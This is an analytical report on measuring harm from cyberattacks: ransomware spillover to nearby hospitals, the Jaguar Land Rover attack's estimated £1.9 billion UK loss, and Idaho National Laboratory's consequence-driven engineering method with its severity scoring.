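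In the 2023 draft of their Medicare study, Neprash and colleagues used attacks from across the United States to examine what usually happens to hospitals near an attacked one, which data from two hospitals in one city cannot show. They had already measured the fall in patient numbers at attacked hospitals. They then repeated the analysis for whole hospital referral regions, comparing regions with an attacked hospital to others in the same state. If patients simply moved to other hospitals nearby, the attacked hospital's total would fall but the region's would not.

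The researchers found that emergency visits in the region did not fall during the first five weeks of an attack, which implies that neighbouring hospitals absorbed nearly all the visits that the attacked hospitals lost. They also took in displaced inpatients. However, Medicare's payments for inpatient care in the region fell by 4.4% in the first week, though this result was only marginally significant. Some patients may have gone without hospital care or received less intensive treatment.

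This changes how to interpret the fall in patient numbers at attacked hospitals. Most of the missing emergency patients went somewhere else, so treating all their visits as care never received would greatly overstate the loss. However, a count of attacked hospitals understates how many places an attack affects. Only about 4% of American hospitals suffered an attack in the study period, but Neprash and colleagues estimate that one in four hospital markets experienced spillover.

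The researchers found no rise in death rates at the neighbouring hospitals, either among patients who were already there when the attack began or among those admitted during its first week. They also found no rise in the share of patients who had to return to hospital within 30 days.

The draft reviews other research on crowding, which has mixed results. One analysis of sudden surges in emergency admissions found that crowded hospitals had more unplanned readmissions. A study of clinics in Senegal found no decline in the quality of care when staff had more patients than usual.

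A third source of evidence is Abouk and Powell's study of attacks in California, a 2024 research letter in the medical journal JAMA. TechTarget's *Healthcare ransomware attacks lead to uptick in ED visits at nearby hospitals* describes their method. They identified eight disruptive attacks, which affected 15 hospitals. For each attacked hospital, they examined unaffected hospitals in the same local area within four miles, or the two closest if none were that near. They adjusted for existing differences between hospitals and for changes across the state.

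Emergency visits at the attacked hospitals fell by 8.1% in the first week and 16.2% in the second, and returned to normal within eight weeks. Visits to nearby hospitals rose temporarily. The data end in 2020, before the San Diego attack, so the letter is independent evidence that patients move to neighbouring emergency departments. Unlike the San Diego studies, it also has a comparison group.

Abouk and Powell found no significant change in admissions at the nearby hospitals. They did not study patients' health. They warn that they may have modestly overstated the disruption because they left out one attack that caused none.

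### How all of these findings could be true

The studies together are good evidence that an attack on one hospital increases the workload at others nearby, because patients go there instead. Emergency visits rose at neighbouring hospitals in San Diego and elsewhere in California, and the national data imply the same.

The Medicare study found that neighbouring hospitals absorbed displaced inpatients, which appears to conflict with the JAMA letter's finding of no significant increase in admissions. But the letter covered only eight attacks and looked only at the closest hospitals. Displaced inpatients could spread among a region's many hospitals, adding too few to any one for a small study to detect. The San Diego result falls between the two findings, since admissions through the two emergency departments rose from 1,614 to 1,722, a smaller increase than the one in visits.

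The more important disagreement is about harm to patients. One explanation is that the San Diego attack was unusually severe. It disrupted a quarter of the county's inpatient care for a month, and the two hospitals studied were less than a mile from the ones that were down. Those two had only 11% of the county's inpatients, so even a modest share of the displaced patients was a lot for them. In the Medicare data, patient numbers at the average attacked hospital recovered within three weeks. Another explanation is that the Medicare analysis of neighbours included every other hospital in the region, many of which may have received few extra patients. The average across all of them could stay flat even if the nearest hospitals were in serious trouble.

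The studies also measured different patients. Cardiac arrest patients are a tiny fraction of hospital admissions, so a sharp rise in their deaths would hardly affect a hospital's overall death rate. Some people whose hearts stop outside hospital die in the emergency department, and an analysis of admitted patients would probably omit them. The Medicare patients were mostly older than the average visitor to the San Diego emergency departments, who was about 50.

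Their definitions of a bad outcome also differ. During the San Diego attack, four people survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital, but only one had good brain function. The Medicare analysis would have counted all four as survivors, because a count of deaths leaves out severe harms such as permanent brain damage.

The cardiac arrest result may also be mostly chance or reflect sicker patients, and neighbouring hospitals may usually cope. The Medicare study is much better designed to identify a cause, because it covers many attacks and compares the affected regions with others. It did not detect extra deaths, which makes a large general effect on patients at neighbouring hospitals unlikely. There could still be a small effect, or a large one among the few patients who need treatment within minutes.

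The evidence that patients moved and waits grew longer is much stronger than the evidence for any number of deaths at neighbouring hospitals. The average results may also be a poor guide if attacks become more frequent, because neighbours can absorb patients only while they have working computers and some spare capacity. If attackers used AI tools to hit several hospitals in one area at once, the harm could be much more than several times that of a single attack.

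### New Hampshire in November and December 2026

The same process occurred recently at a small hospital, Monadnock Community Hospital in Peterborough, New Hampshire, which detected network problems on the afternoon of 8 November 2026. By 10 November it was in its second day without phones or internet, could not accept inbound patients and had cancelled outpatient laboratory and radiology appointments, according to McLaughlin (2026), in *Monadnock Community Hospital faces second day of phone and internet outages*.

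Monadnock Community Hospital told the public on 16 November that a "cyber incident", a term that covers more than ransomware, had caused its outage. It expected to restore its systems by the end of the month but missed that date. McLaughlin (2026), in *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems*, reported on 2 December that the outage had entered its fourth week and that federal law enforcement was investigating. The hospital had restored several smaller internal programs, but some elective operations remained cancelled and managers could not say when full service would return.

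Monadnock had been diverting ambulances since 9 November. By early December, its outage was also affecting Cheshire Medical Center in Keene, a different town, even though Cheshire's own computers were working. EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026) reports that Cheshire asked ambulance crews to take noncritical patients elsewhere when that was medically appropriate and safe.

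The length of an ambulance diversion matters as much as whether one happens. In late October, attackers disrupted UNM Health in New Mexico and claimed to have accessed 36,000 systems. UNM Health said the attackers had reached only users' devices, not its core servers. It diverted ambulances for two hours, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026). Monadnock's diversion, by contrast, had lasted more than three weeks when Cheshire asked for relief.

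To find out whether patients around Keene were harmed, researchers would need the kind of records Dameff and colleagues had for San Diego and the ambulance times Pham and colleagues lacked. They would also need to know promptly that an outage had begun, but Monadnock took eight days to publicly confirm a cyber incident. The San Diego researchers' centre now monitors public internet signals for signs that a hospital has gone offline. It is also developing a portable set of hospital computer systems, which it hopes could cut an outage from weeks or months to days or even hours. In one trial on campus, the team set up the systems in 42 minutes.

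## The Jaguar Land Rover attack and losses along a supply chain

A cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, began on 31 August 2025. JLR shut down its IT systems and stopped making cars for about five weeks. Thousands of companies whose own computers still worked also lost money, mostly because orders for JLR car parts stopped. In San Diego, by contrast, neighbouring hospitals had suffered because too many patients came to them. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit organisation, put the total loss to the UK at £1.9 billion.

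No investigator has publicly linked AI to the attack or to that spring's attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op, which the Centre assessed on the same scale. These attacks are therefore useful for studying how to measure harm, but not for estimating how much of it AI causes.

It is still unclear who attacked JLR. A hacking group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility at first, but The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026), a reprinted New York Times investigation, attributes the attack to Russian hackers. Investigators had not established whether the hackers worked for the Russian state, according to The Next Web's *Russian hackers were behind the Jaguar Land Rover attack* (2026). *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attackers seem not to have demanded a ransom.

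### A hurricane scale for cyberattacks

The insurer CFC and the law firm Weightmans launched the Centre, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale*, and Pearson of Reuters reports that the insurance industry funds it. In *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (2025), Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology writes that insurers wanted such a body because, while they can price routine attacks on single companies, they have few past claims to help them price an event that affects many customers at once. James Burns of CFC therefore proposed a scale like the one for hurricanes. A policy could then exclude, say, Category 5 events, and customers would find that easier to understand than pages of legal definitions.

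That use creates a possible conflict of interest, since an insurer with such a policy would save money if the Centre rated an event higher. The Centre has some protection against this because a technical committee of outside experts assigns the category and the Centre publishes its reasoning. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, chairs the committee.

The Centre assesses an event if it could cost more than £100 million, affects several organisations and has left enough data to analyse. It aims to finish within 30 days. The category, from one to five, depends on the total financial loss and the number of organisations affected. An organisation counts as affected if the event cost its UK operations at least £1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*. A garage that lost £1,000 adds as much to this count as JLR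 does, so the count measures how widely the harm spread but not how much each organisation lost.

The financial loss includes interrupted business, the cost of responding to the attack and restoring data, extortion payments, stolen funds and knock-on losses at other firms. The Centre says it leaves out fines, legal liability and harm to individuals because these costs are not known soon after an attack and many of them only move money from one party to another.

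In 2024 the Centre tried its method on three earlier attacks. Computer Weekly reports that some of the most talked-about attacks were not necessarily the most damaging to the British economy. It cites the 2023 attack on the file-transfer service MOVEit, which affected more than 2,000 organisations and exposed the personal data of about 64 million people.

### How the Centre reached £1.9 billion

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) estimated that the JLR attack cost £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and affected more than 5,000 UK organisations. It published the estimate on 22 October, using information available by 17 October. The attack was a Category 3 event because the loss fell between £1 billion and £5 billion and more than 2,700 organisations suffered a material loss. According to TechInformed, JLR itself bore more than half of the cost, and the rest fell on its supply chain and on local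 businesses, such as those in hospitality.

The Centre began its estimate of JLR's losses with lost production. British plants built nearly 5,000 fewer vehicles a week during the shutdown, and the Centre estimated that each week cost JLR's UK manufacturing £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs. Fixed costs are those a company pays even when it makes nothing, such as factory rent.

Other ways of counting give very different results. Early in the shutdown, Car Dealer Magazine quoted an estimate that JLR would soon have lost about £1 billion of output but only about £70 million of profit. The difference is large because a carmaker that stops production also stops buying steel and seats. The Centre's measure falls between the two, since it subtracts the costs JLR avoided but not the ones it still had to pay. Pearson reports that analysts put JLR's loss at around £50 million a week, less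 than half the Centre's figure.

The choice of measure matters even more along a supply chain. Suppose a supplier would have sold JLR a seat for £500. The price of the finished car includes that £500, so adding the two companies' lost sales would count the seat twice. Adding each company's lost profit and fixed costs avoids this double counting.

JLR has nearly 1,000 direct suppliers, and thousands of other firms supply those suppliers. The Centre did not have accounts from all of them, so it estimated their losses from the same assumptions about car production that it used for JLR. It also assumed that JLR would keep its key suppliers solvent, even though one supplier had taken out a personally backed loan to support the business.

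The attack disrupted JLR's invoicing, which put suppliers at risk of running out of money. JLR said in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) of 25 September that it was working to clear a backlog of payments. A late payment can bankrupt a small firm that still has to pay its staff, even though the delay is not itself a loss. The government agreed to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan so that JLR could support its suppliers. If important suppliers had closed anyway, JLR might have been unable to build cars even after its own systems were working again.

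Dealers lost business in other ways. The shutdown began on 1 September, the day a new registration plate came into use, and Car Dealer Magazine reports that dealers struggled to register cars and could not order parts.

The length of the disruption was the most important assumption, since a faster recovery would have made the loss considerably smaller. JLR announced a limited restart on 8 October, and the Centre assumed that production would then rise in a straight line until it returned to normal in early January 2026. It based that date on experts' advice and JLR's slow restart after the pandemic shutdowns. Five weeks at £108 million a week come to £540 million, well below JLR's share of the total, so the months of reduced production presumably account for much of the rest of that share.

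The Centre was also unsure whether the attackers had affected JLR's operational technology, the computers that control physical processes such as a production line. The October restart suggested little damage there, but the Centre warned that serious damage could push the loss above £2.1 billion, the top of the range its model produced under its assumptions.

### The same scale applied to two retailers

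The Centre's first live assessment covered the attacks on M&S and the Co-op in April 2025. It treated them as a single event because one group was probably behind both, and the attacks were close together and used similar methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* reports that the Centre left out an attack on Harrods around the same time because it knew too little about the cause and impact. These decisions affect the result because two attacks counted as one event can reach a higher category than either would alone.

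| | M&S and the Co-op | JLR |
|---|---|---|
| Companies attacked | Two | One |
| Category | 2 | 3 |
| Estimated UK loss | £270 million to £440 million | £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion |
| Main disruption | Online sales and the supply of goods to shops | Car production |
| Where the loss fell | Mostly the two retailers, with some at suppliers and partners | Just over half at JLR, the rest at thousands of other firms |

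Insurance Day's *M&S and Co-op cyber attacks could cost up to £440m* describes the retail losses as "narrow and deep". M&S closed its online services for about two months, but its shops stayed open. Many of the retailers' suppliers could presumably sell at least some of their goods to other shops, but a company that makes a part for one Range Rover model may have no other customer for it, so it has to stop when JLR does.

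The JLR attack also differs from WannaCry and NotPetya, which harmed many organisations by infecting their computers. In Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*, Will Mayes, the Centre's chief executive, says people tend to expect widespread losses to come from shared technology, such as a cloud service or widely used software. The JLR losses spread through cancelled orders. The attackers compromised only one company, but the estimated loss was at least three times that of the retail case.

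The two events are only one category apart, which obscures much of that difference. Category 3 alone covers losses from £1 billion to £5 billion. Broad bands suit an insurance policy, which needs a clear cut-off, but the estimates behind the categories are better for comparing the harm from two attacks. The categories also do not distinguish between a firm whose computers stopped working and one that lost its main customer.

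### Testing the estimate against later figures

Leiserson praised the speed of the Centre's work but wrote in November 2025 that it would need to check its first assessments in 2026, when more data would be available. The Centre does not appear to have revised the JLR figure. In December 2026, O'Hanlon still called the attack a "£2bn cyber crisis" in *JLR's Smyth reflects on last year's cyber crisis*, but repeating the estimate in later articles does not make it more certain.

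JLR's accounts show serious disruption, but not how much of the company's loss the attack caused. JLR lost £559 million between July and September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jaguar Land Rover Slumps to £559 Million Loss on Cyberattack* (2025). Production stopped for only the last of those three months, and Auto Express notes that American tariffs had already made the year difficult. The accounts also include JLR's business abroad, while the Centre counted only UK losses.

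JLR's shipments in the next quarter give some support to the Centre's assumption of a slow recovery. They fell by 43% between October and December, according to Briefly's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack set to wipe 3bn off sales*, an aggregator's summary of a news report. The effects therefore lasted well beyond the five-week shutdown. But shipments do not show when production returned to normal, since a finished car may take weeks to reach a dealer overseas. The same article puts lost sales in the quarter at more than £3 billion. That is more than the Centre's whole estimate, but it is lost revenue, so it does not show that the Centre's figure was too low.

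A lower figure, from the former FBI cyber official Cynthia Kaiser, is harder to reconcile with the Centre's estimate. Muncaster quotes her as saying that the attack cost JLR about $350 million in its 2026 financial year, whereas the Centre's estimate implies that JLR lost more than £950 million in the UK alone. Both could be correct if Kaiser's figure covers only expenses that JLR attributed directly to the attack, such as rebuilding its systems. If it also includes lost profit and the cost of idle factories, the Centre's estimate was much too high.

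National output figures include suppliers as well as JLR. The Star's article says the attack slowed manufacturing in the third quarter of 2025. This supports the claim that the damage was large enough to affect the wider economy, but it cannot confirm the total, because output also changes for other reasons and one quarter's figures leave out production that firms made up later.

The retail estimate may have been too low. Pearson reports that M&S lost about £300 million, and Computer Weekly puts the Co-op's costs at £206 million. The total of about £506 million is above the Centre's upper estimate of £440 million, even before counting any losses at suppliers. However, the companies' figures may include lost sales, which are usually much larger than lost profit.

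### What the total leaves out

Some of the lost production was only delayed. A customer who could not buy a Range Rover in September might have bought one in March, and JLR could have run extra shifts to build it. The Centre allowed for this by assuming that JLR would produce at 120% of its normal rate for three months. At that rate a factory needs five weeks to make up for one lost week, so three months would recover only a small part of the missing output. If JLR and its suppliers caught up more than this, the true loss was smaller than the Centre estimated.

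The Centre measures losses at the affected organisations, so it does not subtract what their competitors gained. Some people who could not order clothes from M&S will have bought them from another shop, and some car buyers will have chosen another make. The economy as a whole lost less from those missed sales than M&S and JLR did.

Other omissions make the total too low. The Centre excluded JLR's overseas operations and its foreign suppliers and dealers, although factories in Slovakia, Brazil, India and China had also stopped. Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company ImmuniWeb, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* that £1.9 billion may be a small fraction of the true cost, for instance if rivals abroad use stolen trade secrets. JLR confirmed that the attackors had stolen data, but Kolochenko gives no estimate of the true cost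 and no evidence that a competitor has used the data.

The Centre's £1.9 billion estimate does not include harm to individuals, and the most important omission is harm to workers. The Centre's report does describe pay cuts and layoffs, and it warns that insecure work can damage people's health. Not Ltd's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack to take 'weeks not days' to fix* reports that Evtec, WHS Plastics and OPmobility, three suppliers that together employ more than 6,000 people, temporarily laid off staff. Auto Express reports a union's claim that employers told some workers to apply for Universal Credit, a state benefit for people on low incomes.

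If an estimate leaves out workers' losses, it can be lower for the same shutdown when employers pass more of the harm on to their staff. A supplier that keeps paying its idle staff bears the cost of their wages, which can appear in the total as a business loss. If it lays them off without pay, its own loss is smaller and the workers bear the cost instead.

A national total also does not show how concentrated the harm was. Oxford Economics' *The economic footprint of JLR in the UK* estimates that in 2024 JLR, its suppliers and the spending they supported accounted for 4.7% of the West Midlands economy. A family there might have had one person at JLR and another at a parts maker, both without work in the same month.

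Insurance may not have helped the suppliers. Policies typically cover damage to a company's own systems, but they may not cover the loss of an important customer, as the Centre points out in *Jaguar Land Rover attack most economically damaging cyber event to hit UK* (Wells, 2025). A parts maker with sound computers, good backups and a cyber insurance policy could still have had to bear the whole loss.

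## Consequence-driven engineering in industrial security

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US Department of Energy research centre, have developed a method for considering the consequences of a cyberattack before it happens, whereas the Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack afterwards. In this method, called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), an organisation first decides which events it could not tolerate. It then works out which of its systems could cause them, and changes its equipment or procedures so that a cyberattack cannot cause them or would do less harm.

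### Origin and users

CCE began in 2016 with $300,000 of INL's own research money (Oberhaus, 2025, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*). INL had spent years finding and closing vulnerabilities in energy systems, and its researchers had concluded nobody could patch them all. They wanted a physical safeguard that would limit the damage if an attack got through. Two federal departments encouraged them to try the idea with a company, and Florida Power & Light, an electricity supplier, became the first test case.

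The programme received more than $40 million in federal funding between 2018 and July 2025. By then INL had carried out more than 35 training and security projects with US utilities and defence installations and licensed the method to 11 companies. A presentation by Bochman (2019), INL's senior grid strategist, also lists water organisations in Massachusetts, California and Hawaii.

Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE) applies a broader approach called cyber-informed engineering, in which engineers consider sabotage while designing a system instead of adding security afterwards. *Cyber-Informed Engineering* (Anderson and Price, 2015) argued that existing safety methods attribute accidents to broken equipment and human error. A cyberattack can instead make working equipment do something its designers never intended while showing the operator false information.

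*Restoring Trust*, a book chapter on the approach, quotes Chuck Forshee, who helped install digital controls at an INL test reactor in the early 1990s. His team knew that components would fail and software would have bugs, but "did not consider sabotage". The *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* (2023) offers 12 principles, with questions for engineers to ask at each stage of a system's life. Under consequence-focused design, the principle closest to CCE, engineers identify the functions a system must keep performing and the harm it must prevent.

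### The assumption that the attacker gets in

In the 2016 paper that introduced CCE, Idaho National Laboratory (INL) distinguished indiscriminate attacks from those aimed at a particular organisation. Good routine security can repel indiscriminate attacks, but INL argued that an advanced attacker who targets an organisation will get in. INL's book about the method, *Countering Cyber Sabotage*, assumes that the attackers are already inside, have studied the systems undetected and are preparing to strike.

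This assumption allows a CCE team to set likelihood aside and rank events by severity alone. *Survey of Cyber Risk Analysis Techniques for Use in the Nuclear Industry*, by INL researchers Eggers and Le Blanc (2021), explains why the likelihood of a deliberate attack is hard to estimate. Nuclear engineers can calculate the chance of many accidents from long records of equipment failures, but they have little data on cyberattacks at nuclear plants. Attackers also adapt to the defences they meet, and the appeal of a target depends on each attacker's motives and skill. Analysts cannot assign a probability to every possible attack because they cannot list them all.

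Eggers and Le Blanc still treat likelihood as part of risk, but they describe a method for assessing physical security at nuclear facilities that avoids estimating the likelihood of an attack by using its difficulty instead. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* finds a similar lack of data for water systems, where operators cannot learn enough about attackers' identities, motives and abilities to use the standard formulas. It proposes calculating the probability that a given attack would succeed against a facility's defences.

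That proposal suggests a gap in the case for CCE's assumption, because not knowing how often attackers will try does not imply that they will always succeed. In the espionage campaign Anthropic reported, for example, most of the attempted intrusions failed.

In *Consequence and INL's CCE*, Dale Peterson (2021), who interviewed two of the method's developers, raises a related objection to the premise that skilled attackers will get in whatever an operator does. If that were true, further security controls would be a waste of money, and the operator should spend only on limiting the harm. Peterson thinks operators can make a successful attack unlikely, though never impossible, and should spend each dollar where it reduces risk the most.

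The assumption is easier to defend as a rule for planning. If an event would bankrupt a company or kill people, its engineers can look for a way to prevent it without first agreeing on how likely it is. But an operator cannot use the rule to decide whether to spend money on preventing a rare catastrophe or smaller attacks that happen every year, because that choice depends on how often each occurs.

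### Choosing the events to prevent

*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes Consequence Prioritization, the first of the method's four phases. A team of engineers and security specialists assumes the attacker already has physical and digital access, including every password. It also assumes the attacker understands the equipment and has the necessary money, expertise and tools.

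The team then agrees on how much harm would be intolerable and which systems to examine. An electricity company might consider only outages involving its transmission system that would cost more than $1 million to repair. It can leave out systems it does not control, such as its water supply.

Within those limits, the team proposes events, meaning end results such as a long power cut, whatever the method of attack. It considers past accidents, engineering failures and natural disasters as well as known cyberattacks, to avoid overlooking unusual forms of sabotage. It then removes any event that a cyberattack could not cause, briefly explains in writing how each remaining event might happen, and scores those events for severity.

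Specialists in the electricity industry developed six example criteria. The team scores each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on every criterion, with 0 for an inconsequential effect. Each criterion has a weight, usually from 1 to 3, that reflects the organisation's priorities.

| Criterion | Weight | Low (1 point) | Medium (3 points) | High (5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | Less than 300 megawatts of demand unserved | 301 to 1,500 megawatts | More than 1,500 megawatts |
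| Duration | 3 | All service back in less than a day | 1 to 5 days | 5 days or more |
| Attack breadth | 3 | Recovery possible with resources at hand | Recovery needs extra time or staff | Many parts affected, recovery time unknown |
| System integrity | 2 | Operator can restore the system and trust it | Operator lacks the resources to restore trust in it | Operator can restore the system but not trust it |
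| Safety | 2 | Risk to people on site only | Risk to people beyond the site | Possible loss of life, on or off site |
| Cost | 1 | Significant but affordable | Financial recovery takes years | Cash crisis and possible bankruptcy |

The guide sets separate area and duration thresholds for lost generating capacity. Attack breadth covers how widely the organisation uses the affected technology and how much that complicates repairs. For example, an attack on thousands of household electricity meters might take a long time to fix because technicians would have to work on so many devices.

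With these weights, the formula is:

**Impact points = 3 × area + 3 × duration + 3 × attack breadth + 2 × system integrity + 2 × safety + 1 × cost**

**Severity score = impact points ÷ maximum possible points × 100**

An event with the top mark on every criterion would score 70 points, so 70 is the maximum in the second formula. The team can set a cut-off and take only the events above it into the later phases. Before continuing, the team presents the list to senior managers, who have to agree with the findings and commit staff and money to the rest of the work.

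### The laboratory's worked example

Freeman and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a real accident, which they treat as though it were a cyber event. While engineers were commissioning a power plant, an interruption to its electricity supply disabled the control system, and a new steam turbine was extensively damaged. Repairs cost $12 million, and the plant lost $30 million in income.

The team gave area only 1 point because the utility could supply its customers by other means. Duration got the full 5 points because the team believed recovery had taken more than a month. Attack breadth got 3 because the problem could have affected several systems and the utility's other plants.

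System integrity also got 3, on the reasoning that managers would have to treat the system as compromised until investigators had examined it. The team gave safety 1 point for a possible risk to staff on site, and cost 3 points because it expected financial recovery to take several years. The calculation was:

**3(1) + 3(5) + 3(3) + 2(3) + 2(1) + 1(3) = 38 points**

Dividing 38 by 70 gives a severity score of 54%. The score is useful only for ranking events that the same team has scored with the same criteria and weights. It is not a probability or a share of some measurable amount of harm. An event that scores 54% is not necessarily twice as bad as one that scores 27%, because the points for low, medium and high are a convention.

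The example also shows that the score counts losses to the utility itself. The accident received more than half of the possible points, mostly because the plant took so long to repair, even though the utility's customers may not have noticed it.

If a team lacks the information to score an event on one criterion, it can drop that criterion and recalculate the maximum. Without attack breadth, the turbine accident scores 29 points out of 55, or 53%, which is almost the same as before, partly because the team had given attack breadth a middling mark. Dropping duration, the only criterion with full marks, would have lowered the score more. Freeman and colleagues warn that a score based on fewer criteria is less valid.

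### From an event to an engineering change

In the second phase, System-of-Systems Analysis, the team maps everything that each chosen event depends on, including equipment, software, maintenance, purchasing, and outside suppliers and contractors. The team also looks for "unverified trust", where the organisation relies on a system or partner it has never checked. The resulting file would be very useful to an attacker, so Freeman and colleagues tell teams to decide how to protect it before collecting anything.

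In the third phase, the team takes an attacker's point of view and examines how sabotage could cause each event, to learn where to intervene.

In the final phase, the team looks for protections, which make an event impossible to cause by cyber means. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a storage tank that must not overflow. A computer controls the pump that fills the tank, but engineers can install a separate float switch that physically disconnects the pump when the liquid gets too high. An attacker who took over the computer could then not make the tank overflow by cyber means alone. The switch would change the consequence of the attack without changing the technical compromise.

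When a protection is impossible or undesirable, the team turns to mitigations, which help the organisation detect an attack early, contain it or recover faster. *Restoring Trust* has a similar order of preference, adapted from workplace safety. The best solution is to design the dangerous capability out of the system. Ordinary cybersecurity controls come last, as protective clothing does in factory safety.

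Likelihood becomes relevant again when deciding which changes to make first. Freeman and colleagues suggest considering which methods attackers already use and how difficult each method would be, since both affect what an attacker is likely to try. They also recommend a cost-benefit analysis before any change, because a redesign can create new risks. Managers may still choose to do nothing, but Freeman and colleagues consider the worst case to be an organisation that accepts a risk without knowing about it.

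Peterson was disappointed that CCE combines these engineering changes with a detailed but traditional security assessment. He had expected a method mainly for reducing consequences, because INL had promoted CCE for more than two years on the premise that skilled attackers always get in. He still thought the combination made sense for INL's clients, who had the resources to do both. For operators with mature security programmes, he recommended the simpler approach of identifying the worst events a cyberattack could cause and then finding ways to make them less harmful.

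### What the severity score leaves out

The safety criterion covers only direct effects. Freeman and colleagues exclude safety problems that result from a long outage, although the attacks on hospitals described earlier did much of their harm by keeping systems out of use for days or weeks. The scale's highest level is loss of life, so an event that might kill one person gets the same 5 points as one that might kill hundreds.

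With the example weights, possible deaths add 10 points to an event's total, while an outage of five days or more adds 15. The guide allows an organisation to change the weights, and suggests a weight of 3 for safety if that is the organisation's main concern. The organisation makes this choice itself, even though the people at risk may be its customers or neighbours.

Cost covers the organisation's direct losses, including repairs and replacement power, but not legal claims or other compensation. The cost score also depends on the organisation's size, because a loss that a large utility could absorb might cripple a small one. Losses at suppliers and customers do not count, although other firms bore nearly half of the estimated cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack. A national government could not use these scores to decide which of two companies' worst events would do more harm to the public.

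Idaho National Laboratory's training case, *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020), shows how much the criteria can vary. It concerns an invented country that hopes to sell electricity abroad. The team in the case marks area, cost and safety as not applicable, gives duration a weight of 3 and reduces the weight of attack breadth to 1. A six-hour outage gets full marks for duration because it would damage the country's reputation with foreign buyers, whereas an outage of under a day gets only 1 point in the general example.

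Both versions follow the method correctly, since CCE defines severity by what the operator cannot tolerate. Operators usually know best which failures would stop them from working, but their priorities may differ from the public's. A score based on those priorities includes harm to patients or households only if the operator chose to count it.

Scores also depend on the people who assign them. Freeman and colleagues expect team members to disagree, and advise them to discuss outliers before combining the scores. If the events all score about the same, or one criterion seems to have too little influence, the team may change the weights and thresholds. These changes can make the ranking more useful, but they also allow a team to adjust the method until it gives the expected answer. The guide's main safeguard is to have the team record every change and the reasons for it.

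In a description of a separate research project, Idaho National Laboratory criticised current approaches for relying on experts' subjective judgement without "a firm scientific basis". CCE's scoring has the same weakness, although the description does not mention CCE. No published study appears to have tested whether two teams would rank the same events in the same order.

An attack's effects can also extend beyond the organisation doing the analysis. *Countering Cyber Sabotage* warns about the wider effects of long regional blackouts and of failures in transport and water systems. In its 2016 paper, Idaho National Laboratory proposed that the federal government help identify events that threaten national security, because such events are too large for any one business to guard against. Under the Phase 1 guide, organisations that provide nationally essential services should also consider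 national interests when they set their limits.

One published case did consider harm to others. Oberhaus reports that INL worked with a large natural gas company to find out how an attacker could disrupt the gas supply enough to affect power stations. The team reviewed thousands of miles of pipeline and identified a handful of sites and digital systems that needed better protection. CCE can therefore cover harm to others if the organisation chooses to include it. But a company cannot redesign another company's equipment, and separate analyses by several companies could all miss an attack that hit those companies at once.

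### Pilots and outcomes

Most published evidence on CCE's results comes from INL. According to Oberhaus, the trial at Florida Power & Light succeeded and fundamentally changed how the company ran its digital systems. In that trial, INL identified engineering changes that would stop an attack from spreading through the whole network. INL's *Consequence driven Cyber Informed Engineering* (2021) describes a pilot with a large utility whose engineers said the process had changed how they approached decisions about risk. A product listing in R&D World, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering*, mentions a pilot on an unnamed national security platform and calls the method "transformationally effective".

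These accounts are reasonable evidence that CCE changed how engineers thought and, in Florida, how a company operated, but they do not show how much harm it prevented. Oberhaus gives no figures for outages avoided, recovery times or money saved. Such effects would be hard to measure anyway, because CCE addresses rare events, and a utility that never suffers a catastrophic attack might have escaped one without it.

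In Industrial Cyber's *Harnessing power of CIE, CCE methodologies to build resilience across critical infrastructure*, Tony Turner acknowledges that little public information exists about the success or failure of utilities' early work. Turner, whose company Opswright holds a licence for the method, infers from the continuing activity in the electricity industry that it is "bearing fruit". That is weak evidence, since an industry can use a method for years without knowing whether it reduces harm. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, though, because a full project report would reveal a utility's weakest points.

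The method also takes a lot of work. Idaho National Laboratory (2021) says a project led by its own staff lasts nine to 12 months, with eight to 12 video meetings and about four to six site visits of two or three days each. Ed Suhler of Mission Secure, another licensee, told Industrial Cyber that a full project for a federal programme might involve dozens of people for a year or more. He considers that unrealistic for a town's water system or a solar power site.

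Licensees have therefore developed shorter versions. Suhler's company often skips the lengthy ranking of events because, in his experience, many operators already know what could go wrong and how bad it would be. Turner describes a version called CCE Lite, which keeps the ranking of events and the search for protections but replaces much of the analysis in between with assumptions. INL offers a free two-day course for organisations that want to run the process themselves.

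These versions make CCE affordable for more organisations, but they may be less useful, because a team that relies on assumptions about how its systems connect could miss the most important dependency. Sarah Freeman, who co-wrote the guides, told Industrial Cyber that organisations gain the most from completing all four phases, but that the first alone can help staff agree on which systems matter most to daily operations.

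How well the scoring would work outside the electricity industry is also uncertain. Freeman believes hospitals and banks could benefit from CCE. Turner says CCE's examples, measures and scoring criteria are specific to electric power, although he thinks other industries need to adapt them only slightly. A hospital would need to replace at least the megawatt thresholds and decide how to score delayed treatment.

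### Severity scores and AI capability

No published AI evaluation appears to have used CCE. The closest guidance from AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum's advice to start from the worst plausible outcomes when choosing tests.

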